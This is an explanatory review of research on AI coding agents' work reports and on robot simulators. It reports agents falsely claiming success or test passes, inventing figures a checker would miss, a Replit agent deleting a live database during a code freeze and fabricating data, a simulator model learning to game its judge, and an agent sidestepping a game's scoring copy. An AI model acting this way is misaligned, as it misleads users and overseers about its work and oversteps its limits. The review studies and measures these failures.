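### "Done" after 225 passing tests

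In the study's clearest case, a user wanted the agent to update a pull request from a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, saw them all pass, pushed the result to GitHub and reported "Done."

The agent had pushed to a new branch in the main project, but the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's fork. The user noticed the mistake because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then tried another branch name in the main project, which didn't change the pull request either. Eventually it found the fork, pushed the merged code there and confirmed that the pull request had updated.

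The 225 tests checked what the code did, so none of them could have caught the agent pushing it to the wrong branch. An accurate report would have given the test result and named the branch, so that the user could see the mistake.

Dealing with a false claim took an average of 4.3 further turns from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes, but a tenth of the cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the pauses in which users read, thought and typed. They include finishing or repairing the work, some of which the agent would have had to do even after an honest report.

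Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other SWE-chat sessions. The software was often broken too, so the false report may not have been the main cause.

### How many reports contain an unfaithful claim?

Yang and colleagues drew 500 other SWE-chat sessions at random, because a collection of admitted mistakes can't show how often reports go wrong. They took one work report from each session where they could. One researcher compared every report with the trajectory before it, and a second verified the labels.

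Of the 435 reports in the final sample, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sixty-two reports had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

The 37% figure covers every kind of claim about the work, so it isn't the rate at which agents misreport their tests. In one case, the agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but the user had to press a "Load more" button to see more entries. The researchers didn't count a claim as unfaithful just because no test supported it.

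The researchers say the 37% figure describes their sample, not all of SWE-chat. Some claims lacked the records needed to judge them, which would make the figure too low. The developers in SWE-chat are also early adopters working on public projects, so their agents may behave differently from those at a company with its own release procedures.

### Why other studies report 2% or 76%

An August 2026 study of 8,600 coding-agent sessions gives a far lower figure, although many of its sessions also came from SWE-chat. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. An agent oversells when it gives a reasonable user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports. The study counted a case as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live.

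In one example from the study's grading rules, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the link was on a page that it couldn't open without logging in. This counted as overselling but fell below the threshold for severe, because the user could see at a glance whether the link was there. In an example that did count as severe, a broken tool returned sixteen empty answers to questions meant for the user. The agent then wrote down a dozen decisions that the user had never made and saved them for other agents to follow.

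The standard of proof was also stricter. A language model graded the sessions, a second model argued against every severe finding, and doubtful cases counted as not severe. Under the grading rules, a mistake was not severe if the agent appeared to believe it.

One study also counted sessions while the other counted individual work reports, but this should have narrowed the gap. A session can contain several reports, so if both studies had applied the same standard, the share of sessions with a false claim should be at least as high as the share of reports with one. The severity threshold and the standard of proof probably explain most of the difference between 37% and 1.8%.

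In the same data, the share of unfaithful claims is lower than the share of unfaithful reports, because a report counts as unfaithful if even one of its claims is. Accuracy figures that Yang and colleagues published for an automatic detector imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims in its evaluation, or 21%, were unfaithful.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 16,118 episodes, across 20,574 sessions, in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Inaccurate self-reporting featured in 22.58% of these episodes, or about 18 episodes for every 100 sessions, though a single session may contain several. The count excludes false claims that no developer challenged.

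Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the episodes. But the overall rate of episodes fell, so the problem may not have become more frequent. When Tang and colleagues analysed editor and terminal sessions separately, the growth was not statistically significant in either. Part of the trend may be due to developers increasingly running agents from the terminal, where inaccurate self-reporting accounted for 27% of complaints, compared with 20% in editors.

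For *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then checked 61 of the coding agents' final reports against records of their actions and the feedback they had received. Nine reports (15%) claimed something the records contradicted.

All nine came from the 40 reports that declared the work complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted. If the nine had been spread at random across all 61 reports, the chance that none would fall among those 21 would have been less than 2%. Reports that admit partial completion or failure therefore seem more likely to be accurate about the rest of the work. The evidence is thin, however, because zero out of 21 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%, and because reports that claim less contain fewer statements that could be contradicted.

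The 15% would be much higher if it included every agent that declared poor work complete. Builders declared the work complete in 23 of the reports on newly built agents. Only three of the 50 agents built in this part of the study scored above 50 out of 100 on held-out cases, so at least 20 of those 23 reports described work that scored 50 or less. Wang and colleagues counted such a report as false only if the builder's own records contradicted it, because a builder may honestly believe that an agent works if it passed its practice cases.

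The rate of misreporting can depend heavily on which runs are counted. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review all the files in a folder. The study doesn't cover testing, but claiming to have read an unopened file is much like claiming to have run a test that was never run. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of 1,140 runs. That is 36% of all runs, but 53% of the 774 runs in which the agent missed at least one file and so had something to misreport.

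The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports the highest figure, but it looked only at failed tasks. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents that explicitly signalled completion wrongly reported success in 75.8% of their failures. An agent that ended every task with "done" would score 100% on this measure, even if it failed only one task in a thousand.

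These figures can't be averaged into a single rate, and some of them aren't independent, because Yang and colleagues, Tang and colleagues and the study of 8,600 sessions all used SWE-chat. In the version that Tang and colleagues analysed, the sessions dated from January to April 2026, and Claude models produced 94.9% of the responses whose model was known. SWE-chat therefore reveals little about other companies' models or about models released since then.

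### Do agents invent test runs?

Leading agents seem to rarely report a pass from a test that never ran, which is the most alarming kind of misreport. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents made a series of changes to existing projects. The author's program could read the commands that Claude Code and Codex issued. In all 288 steps it examined, the agents had run the test suite before their final message.

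Running the tests didn't prevent every false claim. The study confirmed 13 overclaims across its experiments. In one case, OpenCode reported that its one test passed, but its work failed all three hidden tests.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) compared final messages with command logs for fourteen combinations of model and agent software, with 18 runs of each. The message conflicted with the log in five runs for Gemini CLI and two for Claude Code. Most combinations had no such runs.

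That count combines three behaviours: claiming that tests pass without running any, running a destructive command without mentioning it, and editing files but saying almost nothing about it. Gemini CLI therefore claimed that tests passed without running any in at most five of its runs, and possibly in none. With only 18 runs per combination, small differences between agents could easily be due to chance.

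Agents may more often run a check and then change the code. In four of the six contradicted reports on newly built agents in *AgentSWE*, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. One of these builders, GPT-5.6 Sol, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases. But the file it delivered differed from every version it had run, so it had no test result for that file, though the last edit may have been harmless.

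Individual users have described worse cases. In *Antigravity bug* (2026), a complaint on a Google developer forum, a user reported that Antigravity's walkthrough included printed output from a passing test suite, but that a search of the computer showed the test files didn't exist. This is one person's account of one session, so it can't show how often this happens. But if the account is accurate, even what looks like raw test output in a walkthrough may be invented.

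### The Replit incident

In a better-documented incident in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the chief executive of SaaStr, was using the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building software. The agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the code.

Lemkin described the events on X as they unfolded. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes his complaint that the agent "lied again in our unit tests, claiming they passed". He found this out when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent to explain why.

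Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company introduced safeguards, including automatic separation of the database developers work on from the one customers use. The deletion is therefore well established, but the false test report is less certain because it rests on Lemkin's account and on what the agent told him when he challenged it.

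The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. According to Fortune, he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options were available. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident database, states that the agent fabricated data "to cover up the error". An AI system wrote that summary, and the false data alone does not show that the agent meant to hide its error.

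### Mistake or deception?

A false claim is deceptive only if the agent has information that the claim is false and makes it anyway in order to mislead. Yang et al. and Smyth et al. avoid the question of deception by checking only whether a claim matches the trajectory. Tang et al. did look for causes, but the logs were not enough to determine the cause of 48% of the inaccurate reports.

Many false claims look like ordinary mistakes. The agent that reported "All clean" had hidden the linter's findings from itself as well as from the user. The agent that pushed good work, with 225 tests, to the wrong branch gained nothing by it. On a long task, an agent may also be relying on a summary of its earlier actions.

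Most of the claims that Yang and colleagues collected made the agent's work sound better than it was, though random errors should sometimes make it sound worse. Part of this imbalance comes from the method, because users rarely object when an agent understates its work. Training may account for the rest. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers reward working code and messages that announce completion because honest reporting is harder to measure. An agent trained this way could learn to claim success too readily without intending to mislead. Training can also counter this tendency, as OpenAI found when it taught Codex to admit that it couldn't do impossible tasks.

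Deception is more plausible when the agent had already seen the contrary evidence. In *AgentSWE*, the model Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was complete and validated, and that every citation led to a source. In the feedback one round earlier, both practice cases had scored 5 out of 100 and no citations had matched.

Even this kind of evidence can be ambiguous. Another *AgentSWE* builder, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, left four performance drops it had recorded out of its report, which made its work look better. It also wrote that two tasks had scored zero in every round, when one of them had scored 36 and 22, which made its work look worse. Carelessness explains both errors more easily than a plan to deceive does.

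An agent's written reasoning can provide stronger evidence of deliberate deception. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run in Thaman's study comes closest to this, because the agent invented its accuracy figures after working out what the checking program would miss. The study of 8,600 sessions treated such reasoning as a sign of a flagrant case. But it also counted cases as severe because of their consequences alone, so its 1.8% figure doesn't measure how often agents lied.

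An agent's confession afterwards is much weaker evidence. When the Antigravity user asked what had gone wrong, the agent replied that it had entered a "simulated success loop". It was composing a plausible answer to a question, just as it had composed the walkthrough, so the user's search for the missing files is better evidence than the agent's explanation.

*Truthgate* (2026) describes an experiment that separates cheating from hiding it. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, had to fix faulty functions in projects where one test contradicted the others. A program outside the agent's control logged every change and reran the original tests. The agent did 12 runs under each of three sets of instructions.

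When the instructions didn't forbid editing tests, the agent changed the contradictory test and declared the work done in nine of 12 runs. It disclosed the edit every time, though anyone judging by its actions alone would have counted nine false claims. When the instructions forbade such edits and added, "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", it reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that sentence, it declared the work done in four of 12 runs, but still disclosed the problem.

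The agent hid a failure in none of the 36 runs, which puts the rate in this setting below about 8% by the 3/*n* rule. The experiment tested one small model on simple tasks, and a more capable model might behave differently. It does show that researchers have to read the agent's report as well as the log before they accuse it of lying.

Whether an agent misreports its tests by mistake or to deceive makes no difference to a user deciding whether to accept the work, because the claim is false either way. The motive matters more for predicting what the agent will do next. An agent that makes honest mistakes should make fewer when it can see the complete test output, while a deceptive one might limit its false claims to things nobody checks.

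### A detector for unfaithful claims

A program can compare a claim with the trajectory without determining whether the agent meant to mislead. Yang and colleagues built one, FaithDetector, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a work report and the trajectory up to that point, picks out the claims it can check, and searches for evidence for and against each one. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives its reasons with relevant excerpts.

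The researchers tested it on the 2,356 claims from their random sample. It caught 421 of the 484 unfaithful claims (86.98% recall) and raised false alarms on 42 of the 1,872 faithful ones. Of all the claims it flagged, 90.93% were unfaithful (its precision).

For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Precision fell to 78.75% and recall to 59.71%, so about 195 unfaithful claims went undetected. In one case, the detector distinguished a "Load more" button from infinite scroll, while the simpler method found nothing clearly wrong with the report.

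Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from requiring too much evidence. One agent said that installing a project's packages had created a certain file. The file had not existed before, and the installation, which normally creates it, had succeeded. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never checked whether the file was there.

The scores depend on Yang and colleagues' own labels, and they acknowledge that the detector may share some of the labels' errors. They recommend using it to assist human reviewers, not replace them. Developers could use its results to train agents to report more accurately, but the researchers warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

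## What does a successful simulator run show about the real world?

An agent can report a simulated run accurately and still leave the user unsure whether the plan will work in the real world. Suppose the robot arm in the kitchen example reports that its plan succeeded in simulation, and the log shows that the simulated mug ended up on the simulated shelf. The user wants to know whether the real mug will get there too, and the log doesn't show that.

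A passing unit test settles at least one case, but a successful simulator run doesn't settle even one, because the real arm hasn't moved yet. A simulator can leave out cases that matter, as a test suite can, but it can also be wrong about the cases it covers. (Coding agents have the same problem when they test against a stand-in for another program, as with the plugin that passed its test in 19 milliseconds and then hung.)

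### Three kinds of simulator

A symbolic model describes the world as a list of facts. It describes each action by its preconditions, which are the facts that must hold beforehand, and its effects, which are the facts that change.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mug | The mug is on the counter and the gripper is empty | The gripper holds the mug |
| Put the mug on the shelf | The gripper holds the mug and the shelf has room | The mug is on the shelf and the gripper is empty |

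A program checks a plan by going through the actions in order, confirming that each one's preconditions hold and then updating the list of facts. It would reject a plan that puts the mug on the shelf before picking it up. But the program's model has no weights, distances or forces, so in the model the mug can't slip and the arm can't hit the kettle.

Traditional planning languages also make a closed-world assumption, so any fact missing from the list counts as false. If the camera misses the water on the handle, the handle counts as dry. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption doesn't suit a robot with incomplete information. Its checker can label a plan safe, unsafe or unknown, and it asks the user about the unknowns. On a set of household tasks, the system took no hazardous actions and met 77.3% of the goal conditions.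 That result depends on a vision model describing each object correctly. The checker's rule against metal in a running microwave, for instance, won't help if the vision model mistakes a metal pot for a ceramic one.

The simulator in the kitchen example is a physics engine, which computes how objects move and collide. It can show the mug slipping only if its values for weight and friction are about right, and it simplifies what happens where two surfaces touch. Its images also differ from real ones in lighting and texture. These differences can affect a robot policy, the program that turns camera images into movements, because even an unfamiliar shadow may change what the robot does.

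In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) worked hard to reduce these differences. They generated a 3D model of each object from a photograph, scanned the background and copied the camera positions. They then adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy performed as well as possible. This is reasonable if bad lighting was hurting the policy's performance, but it could also inflate the simulated score so much that reporting it by itself would be misleading.

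A learned world model learns from recordings instead of using equations. It takes the latest camera images and the robot's next movement, generates the image that should follow, and uses that image to predict the one after it. Nobody has to supply a value for friction, which makes the approach attractive for materials that physics engines handle badly, such as rope or living tissue. For *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) recorded about 600 short episodes for each of several tasks, which took one person around six hours per task.

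A learned model has no rule that stops a mug from passing through a shelf. Its errors also build up, because each prediction becomes part of the input to the next. Wang and colleagues found that in 19-second predictions, earlier models let the robot's arm drift out of position, moved objects wrongly or lost small details. Their model runs stably for more than ten minutes, but a stable video can still show the wrong outcome.

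Two simulators of the same system can disagree because their makers made different assumptions. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) gives the example of an epidemic simulator in which closing schools reduces the peak of infections. The effect may come from less contact between children, or from an assumption about who meets whom that doesn't fit the town being modeled. A user who is told only that the simulated policy worked can't tell which of these produced the result.

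### Measuring agreement with reality

Researchers usually judge a simulator by running several policies both in the simulator and on a real robot, then comparing the success rates. One common measure is the Pearson correlation, *r*, which shows how closely the simulated rates follow the real ones along a straight line. If *S* is a policy's simulated success rate, *R* is its real one, and a bar marks the average over all policies, then

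*r* = Σ(*S* − *S̄*)(*R* − *R̄*) / √(Σ(*S* − *S̄*)² × Σ(*R* − *R̄*)²)

A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly a simulator misranks the policies. For each policy, the researcher finds all the others that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest gap in real success rate among those pairs. The MMRV is the average of these gaps over all policies. A perfect score is zero, and swapping two policies with nearly equal real success rates raises the MMRV only slightly.

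Here are three invented policies and two invented simulators:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 80% | 70% |

Simulator Y ranks B above C, although C is 10 points better in reality. The largest violation is 0 for A and 0.10 for both B and C, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.067. The simulator's correlation with the real results is 0.79.

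Simulator X has a correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0, yet every one of its success rates is 20 points too high. It is reliable for choosing the best policy, but not for deciding whether policy C is safe to use around glassware, because C fails one time in five in simulation and two times in five in the real world. To detect this kind of error, researchers also report the mean bias error, the average of simulated minus real success rates, which is 0.20 for both simulators.

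*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for a learned simulator for surgical robots. The team tested three policies at two stages of training on four tasks, such as picking up a needle and tying a knot. Simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.718, but the simulated rates averaged 14 percentage points too high. The simulated video sometimes showed a needle snapping into a misaligned gripper. The opposite error, a needle dropping out of a perfect grip, was less common.

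Zbinden and colleagues also trained a version of the simulator only on recordings of successful attempts. Its success rates were 32.5 points too high, more than twice the error of the full version. Its training data had few examples of a needle falling, so it had little basis for predicting a fall. The MMRV barely changed, from 0.129 to 0.146, so anyone who checked only the rankings would have missed the difference.

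### How well do current simulators do?

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real robot, using five policies on nine tabletop tasks. (A VLA, or vision-language-action, policy takes images and a written instruction.) The researchers changed one thing at a time: the look of the scene, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, or the object itself, swapped for one the policy hadn't seen. They made 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones.

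| Simulator | Average correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.128 |

SIMPLER's averages leave out unfamiliar objects because SIMPLER has no test for them. The averages also hide large differences within a simulator. VLA-Arena's correlation was 0.987 when the wording changed but only 0.241 when the look of the scene changed.

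With only five policies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and only two of the 11 separate correlations behind these averages do. The real-world success rates are also uncertain. Each rests on about 45 runs, which gives a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points, so some of the real-world rankings may be wrong. The researchers say their results shouldn't be read as a definitive ranking of the simulators.

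On the real robot, unfamiliar objects reduced the policies' performance most, followed by a new layout. The order was the same in the REALM simulator. In the VLA-Arena simulator, a new layout reduced performance by far the most and unfamiliar objects much less, so a developer who relied on it would have worked on the wrong weakness first.

The policies had learned mostly from other kinds of images, and some of their failures in simulation came from unfamiliarity with the simulator. When the researchers gave them a little extra training inside REALM, the average correlation rose to 0.878 and the MMRV halved to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, REALM reproduced the policies' real weaknesses less well than with no extra training. The researchers think the policies had begun to overfit to the simulated tasks, much as code can overfit to visible tests.

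### Right on average, wrong about this run

All these measures compare success rates over many runs, but the user with the mug is concerned with one run. Suppose a policy succeeds from 80% of starting positions both in the simulator and in reality, but the failures in each have unrelated causes. In 100 attempts, the simulator shows 80 successes and 20 failures. The real robot succeeds in 64 of those 80 and in 16 of those 20, which is 80% in both cases. The simulator's success rate is exactly right, but a simulated success doesn't change the 80% chance of a real one.

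Badithela and colleagues found a real case of this with π₀, a general-purpose robot policy that they had trained further to put objects into a box. From three starting positions, it averaged 0.983 out of 1 on the real robot and 0.932 in the simulator. Although the averages were close, the correlation between real and simulated scores for individual trials was −0.05, so the simulated scores didn't help predict which real trials would go wrong.

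Individual runs are hard to predict partly because the real robot doesn't always behave the same way. The light changes, someone puts the object down a few millimetres to the left, and some policies are partly random. Badithela and colleagues therefore simulated each real starting position 20 times, moving the object within a two-centimetre square, and averaged the scores. A robot could do the same with the mug. If its plan works from 19 of 20 slightly different positions, the user has better evidence than a single success would give, though it still depends on the simulator's physics.

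### Correcting the simulator with real trials

A biased simulator can still be useful if somebody measures the bias. Badithela and colleagues do this with a method called SureSim. They run a policy on the real robot a few dozen times and simulate each of those trials as well. The average difference within these pairs shows how far off the simulator is. They then run many more simulations and correct their average by that difference:

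estimate = mean of (real − simulated) over the paired trials + mean of the further simulations

One of their experiments used a diffusion policy, which produces movements by gradually refining random noise. The policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and the researchers wanted to know how well it would handle other objects, mostly toy food and kitchen items. A trial scored 0 if the robot failed to grasp the object, 1 if it completed the task, and something in between for partial success.

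Over 60 paired objects, the average score was 0.246 on the real robot and 0.188 in the simulator. Over 700 further simulated objects, it was 0.174. The estimate is therefore

(0.246 − 0.188) + 0.174 = 0.232

This simulator was too pessimistic, unlike the surgical one, so the correction raises the score. The result is a little below the real average of 0.246 because the 60 paired objects were slightly easier in simulation than the other 700. (SureSim's main version averages all 760 simulations instead of only the further ones, which gives 0.233.)

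The correction removes the bias but adds some uncertainty, because it comes from only 60 pairs. With *n* pairs and *N* further simulations, the variance of the estimate is

Var(real − simulated)/*n* + Var(simulated)/*N*

Simulations are easy to run in large numbers, so *N* can be large enough to make the second term negligible. Real trials alone would give a variance of Var(real)/*n*. Simulation therefore helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores has a lower variance than the real scores.

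| Experiment | Correlation across trials | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

For the diffusion policy, the variance falls by almost half. With 60 trials, the standard error (the typical size of the random error in an average) drops from 0.042 to 0.030. For π₀ with three starting positions, the variance doubles and the standard error rises from 0.015 to 0.022, so averaging the real scores without the simulator would have given a more precise estimate.

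The reason lies in the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(real − simulated) = Var(real) + Var(simulated) − 2 Cov(real, simulated)

The covariance is large when real and simulated scores rise and fall together. If they are unrelated, it is zero, and subtracting the simulated score only adds that score's random variation to the real one. Both π₀ experiments used the same robot, policy and simulator. The only difference was that one included a fourth starting position, which was harder both in reality and in simulation, so both scores tended to be lower there. In the other experiment, π₀ almost always succeeded, and the simulator couldn't predict the rare failures.

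The practical savings were smaller than expected from the variances. Based on variance alone, 60 paired trials with the diffusion policy would be as informative as about 116 real ones. But SureSim's confidence interval was only 14.4% narrower than the one from real trials alone, which saved a little over 25% of the real trials. One likely reason is that SureSim guarantees its intervals even for small samples, so it has to allow for extreme values that the variance doesn't reflect.

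The guarantee also requires the paired and the further trials to be random samples from the same range of objects, much as the 3/*n* bound requires tests drawn from actual use. Badithela and colleagues couldn't fully meet this requirement. They had about 120 real objects and took the rest from libraries of 3D models, excluding kinds of object that had no real counterpart. A robot that has made no real trials can't use the method, because it has nothing to compare its simulations with.

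### A right plan, badly carried out

A simulated success can fail to carry over because the plan was wrong, or because the plan was right and the robot fumbled it. Eze and Crick (2026), in *Verify2Act*, counted the two kinds of failure separately. Their system works in four steps:

1. **Propose.** GPT-4o receives a camera image and a goal, such as "put the red block to the left of the blue block", and suggests three plans.
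2. **Imagine.** A learned world model predicts the state of the scene after each step of each plan. It predicts a compact numerical description instead of a full image, which makes it less prone to drift.
3. **Score.** Another trained model, the critic, rates whether each predicted state follows plausibly from the last and whether the final one meets the goal.
4. **Execute.** The arm carries out the plan with the best score.

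If no plan passes, GPT-4o can try again up to twice. After that, the arm carries out an unverified plan anyway.

Eze and Crick tested this on a cheap robot arm with four coloured blocks. They compared it with GPT-4o alone, a world model that generates full images, and an older compact world model called RLA-WM. Each method had 60 episodes, ten for each of six tasks, and all used the same skills for picking up and placing blocks.

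| Method | Succeeded | Failed, wrong plan | Failed, right plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 32 | 4 | 24 |
| Full-image world model | 28 | 4 | 28 |
| RLA-WM | 37 | 3 | 20 |
| Verify2Act | 50 | 0 | 10 |

(The percentages that Eze and Crick give for GPT-4o alone add up to more than 100, so the table shows the 24 failures that remain after subtracting the four wrong plans.)

The critic approved every plan that Verify2Act carried out, and all 60 were right. By the 3/*n* bound, that supports a rate of wrong plans below about 5% on tasks like these. The robot still failed ten times because it dropped or misplaced a block. Its world model couldn't have predicted these failures, because it learned from a simulation without an arm, in which each block moves to its new place with a small random error. When such a robot reports that it verified its plan, the user should read that as a claim about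 the plan only and still allow for the chance of a slip, which was one in six here.

The table shows that Verify2Act had four fewer wrong plans than GPT-4o alone, a difference small enough to be chance, but 14 fewer execution failures. Checking plans in a simulation without an arm shouldn't make the real arm execute them more reliably. The plans it chose may have been easier to carry out, or conditions may have differed between the runs. Either way, catching wrong plans can't explain most of its lead.

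RLA-WM shows that a critic's approval can be weak evidence that a plan will succeed. The critic approved 62% of the plans in those episodes, and the arm carried out the rest unverified. The approved plans succeeded 59% of the time and the unverified ones 67%. With so few episodes, the gap may well be chance, so it doesn't show that verification did harm. But approval gave no reason for extra confidence. Nearly all the plans were right whether or not the critic approved them, and most failures were slips that checking the plan couldn't have predicted.

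RLA-WM was also worse at judging plans. Eze and Crick had both world models rank the possible plans for 42 real scenes, where a random choice would be right about 6% of the time. With ordinary camera images, RLA-WM ranked a correct plan first in 24% of the scenes and Verify2Act's model in 71%. When the researchers redrew each scene in the style of the simulated training images, RLA-WM's figure rose to 71% and the other model's to 98%. However, they used a simulator to decide which plans were correct, so these figures measure agreement with that simulator rather than how well the plans would have worked on a real robot.

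### Checking each step against its prediction

A robot can also test its simulator while it works, by comparing what the simulator predicted for each step with what actually happens. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built a coding agent that does this in puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. Every move counts towards the score, so trial and error lowers it.

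The agent writes its current understanding of the game as a Python program, which serves as its simulator. Whenever it changes the simulator, it is supposed to check that the simulator still reproduces everything the agent has seen so far. It then looks for a sequence of moves that wins in the simulator and passes it to a separate program, the plan executor. The executor makes one move at a time in the real game and compares the resulting screen with the one the simulator predicted. If the two differ, it stops and saves both screens for the agent to study.

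The record of past moves works like a set of visible tests, because the agent can read it and fit its simulator to it, even by writing a special case for each move. The next move works like a held-out test, because the agent must predict the result before seeing it. A plan that runs to the end without a mismatch between predictions and results is therefore much better evidence for the simulator than a perfect match with past moves.

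In May 2026, the agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and eight with GPT-5.4. It isn't clear how much the step-by-step check contributed. Rodionov has not yet made a clean comparison with simpler agents, and early experiments suggested that they might do about as well. The agent could also skip the executor and send moves straight to the game, since only its instructions prohibited this. A mismatch shows that the model is wrong but not how. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes settled on a wrong idea of the game early and kept patching it instead of looking for another.

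These games have no randomness and a simple grid for a screen, so the executor can require an exact match. A camera image will never match a prediction exactly, so a robot needs a tolerance. It will stop for no reason if the tolerance is too small and miss real trouble if it is too large. The timing of the check also matters. If the arm compares prediction and reality just after lifting the mug, it can detect a slipping handle while the mug is still a centimetre above the counter, but by the end of the swing the mug may already be on the floor.

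The most accurate simulator of a game is another copy of the game. In an older version of Rodionov's setup, one agent apparently started a second copy and tested moves there, where they didn't count. Rodionov treated this as cheating and closed the loophole.

### Plans that exploit a simulator's faults

A planner or learning program that searches for whatever succeeds in a simulator may find solutions that work only because of the simulator's errors. In a 1998 experiment, the software researcher Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to develop programs that brake a landing aircraft with a cable. Some programs earned perfect scores by producing a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, though the full force would have acted on a real aircraft.

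Learned simulators have the same weakness. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of the video game Doom, where it had to dodge fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from ever shooting, but this didn't work in the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random so that the agent couldn't rely on a single error.

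A planner can get a bad plan past a simulator without any intent to cheat, just by trying many plans. Suppose a simulator wrongly accepts only 2% of bad plans, and a planner tries 100 bad plans for a task the robot can't do. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one plan gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The same thing happens when a coding agent keeps trying until its tests pass. A robot that says its plan succeeded in simulation should also say how many plans it tried first.

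The simulator itself can learn to look successful. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen Team, describes a language model that simulates computer environments, such as a terminal, a search engine or an Android phone. Given a command, it writes the output that a real terminal would probably show. The team uses it mainly to train other agents. They trained the simulator partly by reinforcement learning, with another language model scoring each predicted output for accuracy, realism and other qualities.

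The model learned to raise its marks by adding assurances to its output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which did not make the simulation more accurate. An agent that ran its tests in such a simulated terminal might read that they had all passed, and could quote that result accurately in its work report even though no tests had run.

The Qwen Team took three precautions. For some training examples, a program scored the output, and wording couldn't influence that score, though it made up only a tenth of the combined reward. The judge had to compare predictable content, such as the text of a known file, with the real output and accept only an exact match. The team also removed the model's reasoning before the judge saw the answer, so the model couldn't use it to praise its own work. *Qwen-AgentWorld* doesn't give figures for how often the assurances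 appeared before or after these changes.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes another language-model simulator, which relies partly on instructions. The model is instructed to act as the environment, not to help the agent, and to reproduce the real system's errors and failures. It also receives a record of how the real system has behaved and must cite whatever it relied on. A person can use those citations to trace a simulated success back to something that happened on a real machine, which isn't possible with a bare prediction that the command worked.

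## Can people judge an agent's work from its test evidence?

Researchers made most of the comparisons between claims and records described so far, and could spend as long as they liked on each. A user who gets a finished task back may spend only a minute on it and read little more than a line such as "all 256 tests pass".

Suppose a user asks an agent to add refunds to a billing program. The project already has 264 tests, none of them about refunds, and the agent writes six more. The test program runs 256 of the 270 and skips 14 that need a database. The agent then edits the refund code one last time. "All 256 tests pass" is true of that run, but the user can't tell from it which behaviour the tests covered, who wrote them, how many were skipped or which version of the code was tested. The large number makes the check sound thorough, although only six tests are about refunds.

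The agent could have reported all of this in a few more words: "256 of 270 tests passed, and 14 that need a database didn't run. Six cover refunds, and I wrote those. I edited the refund code after the run."

### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much agents' final messages leave out. They used 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions that several studies of misreporting also used. For the 5,115 sessions with both a final message and a log of actions, they matched each claim in the message to an action in the log. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of the actions.

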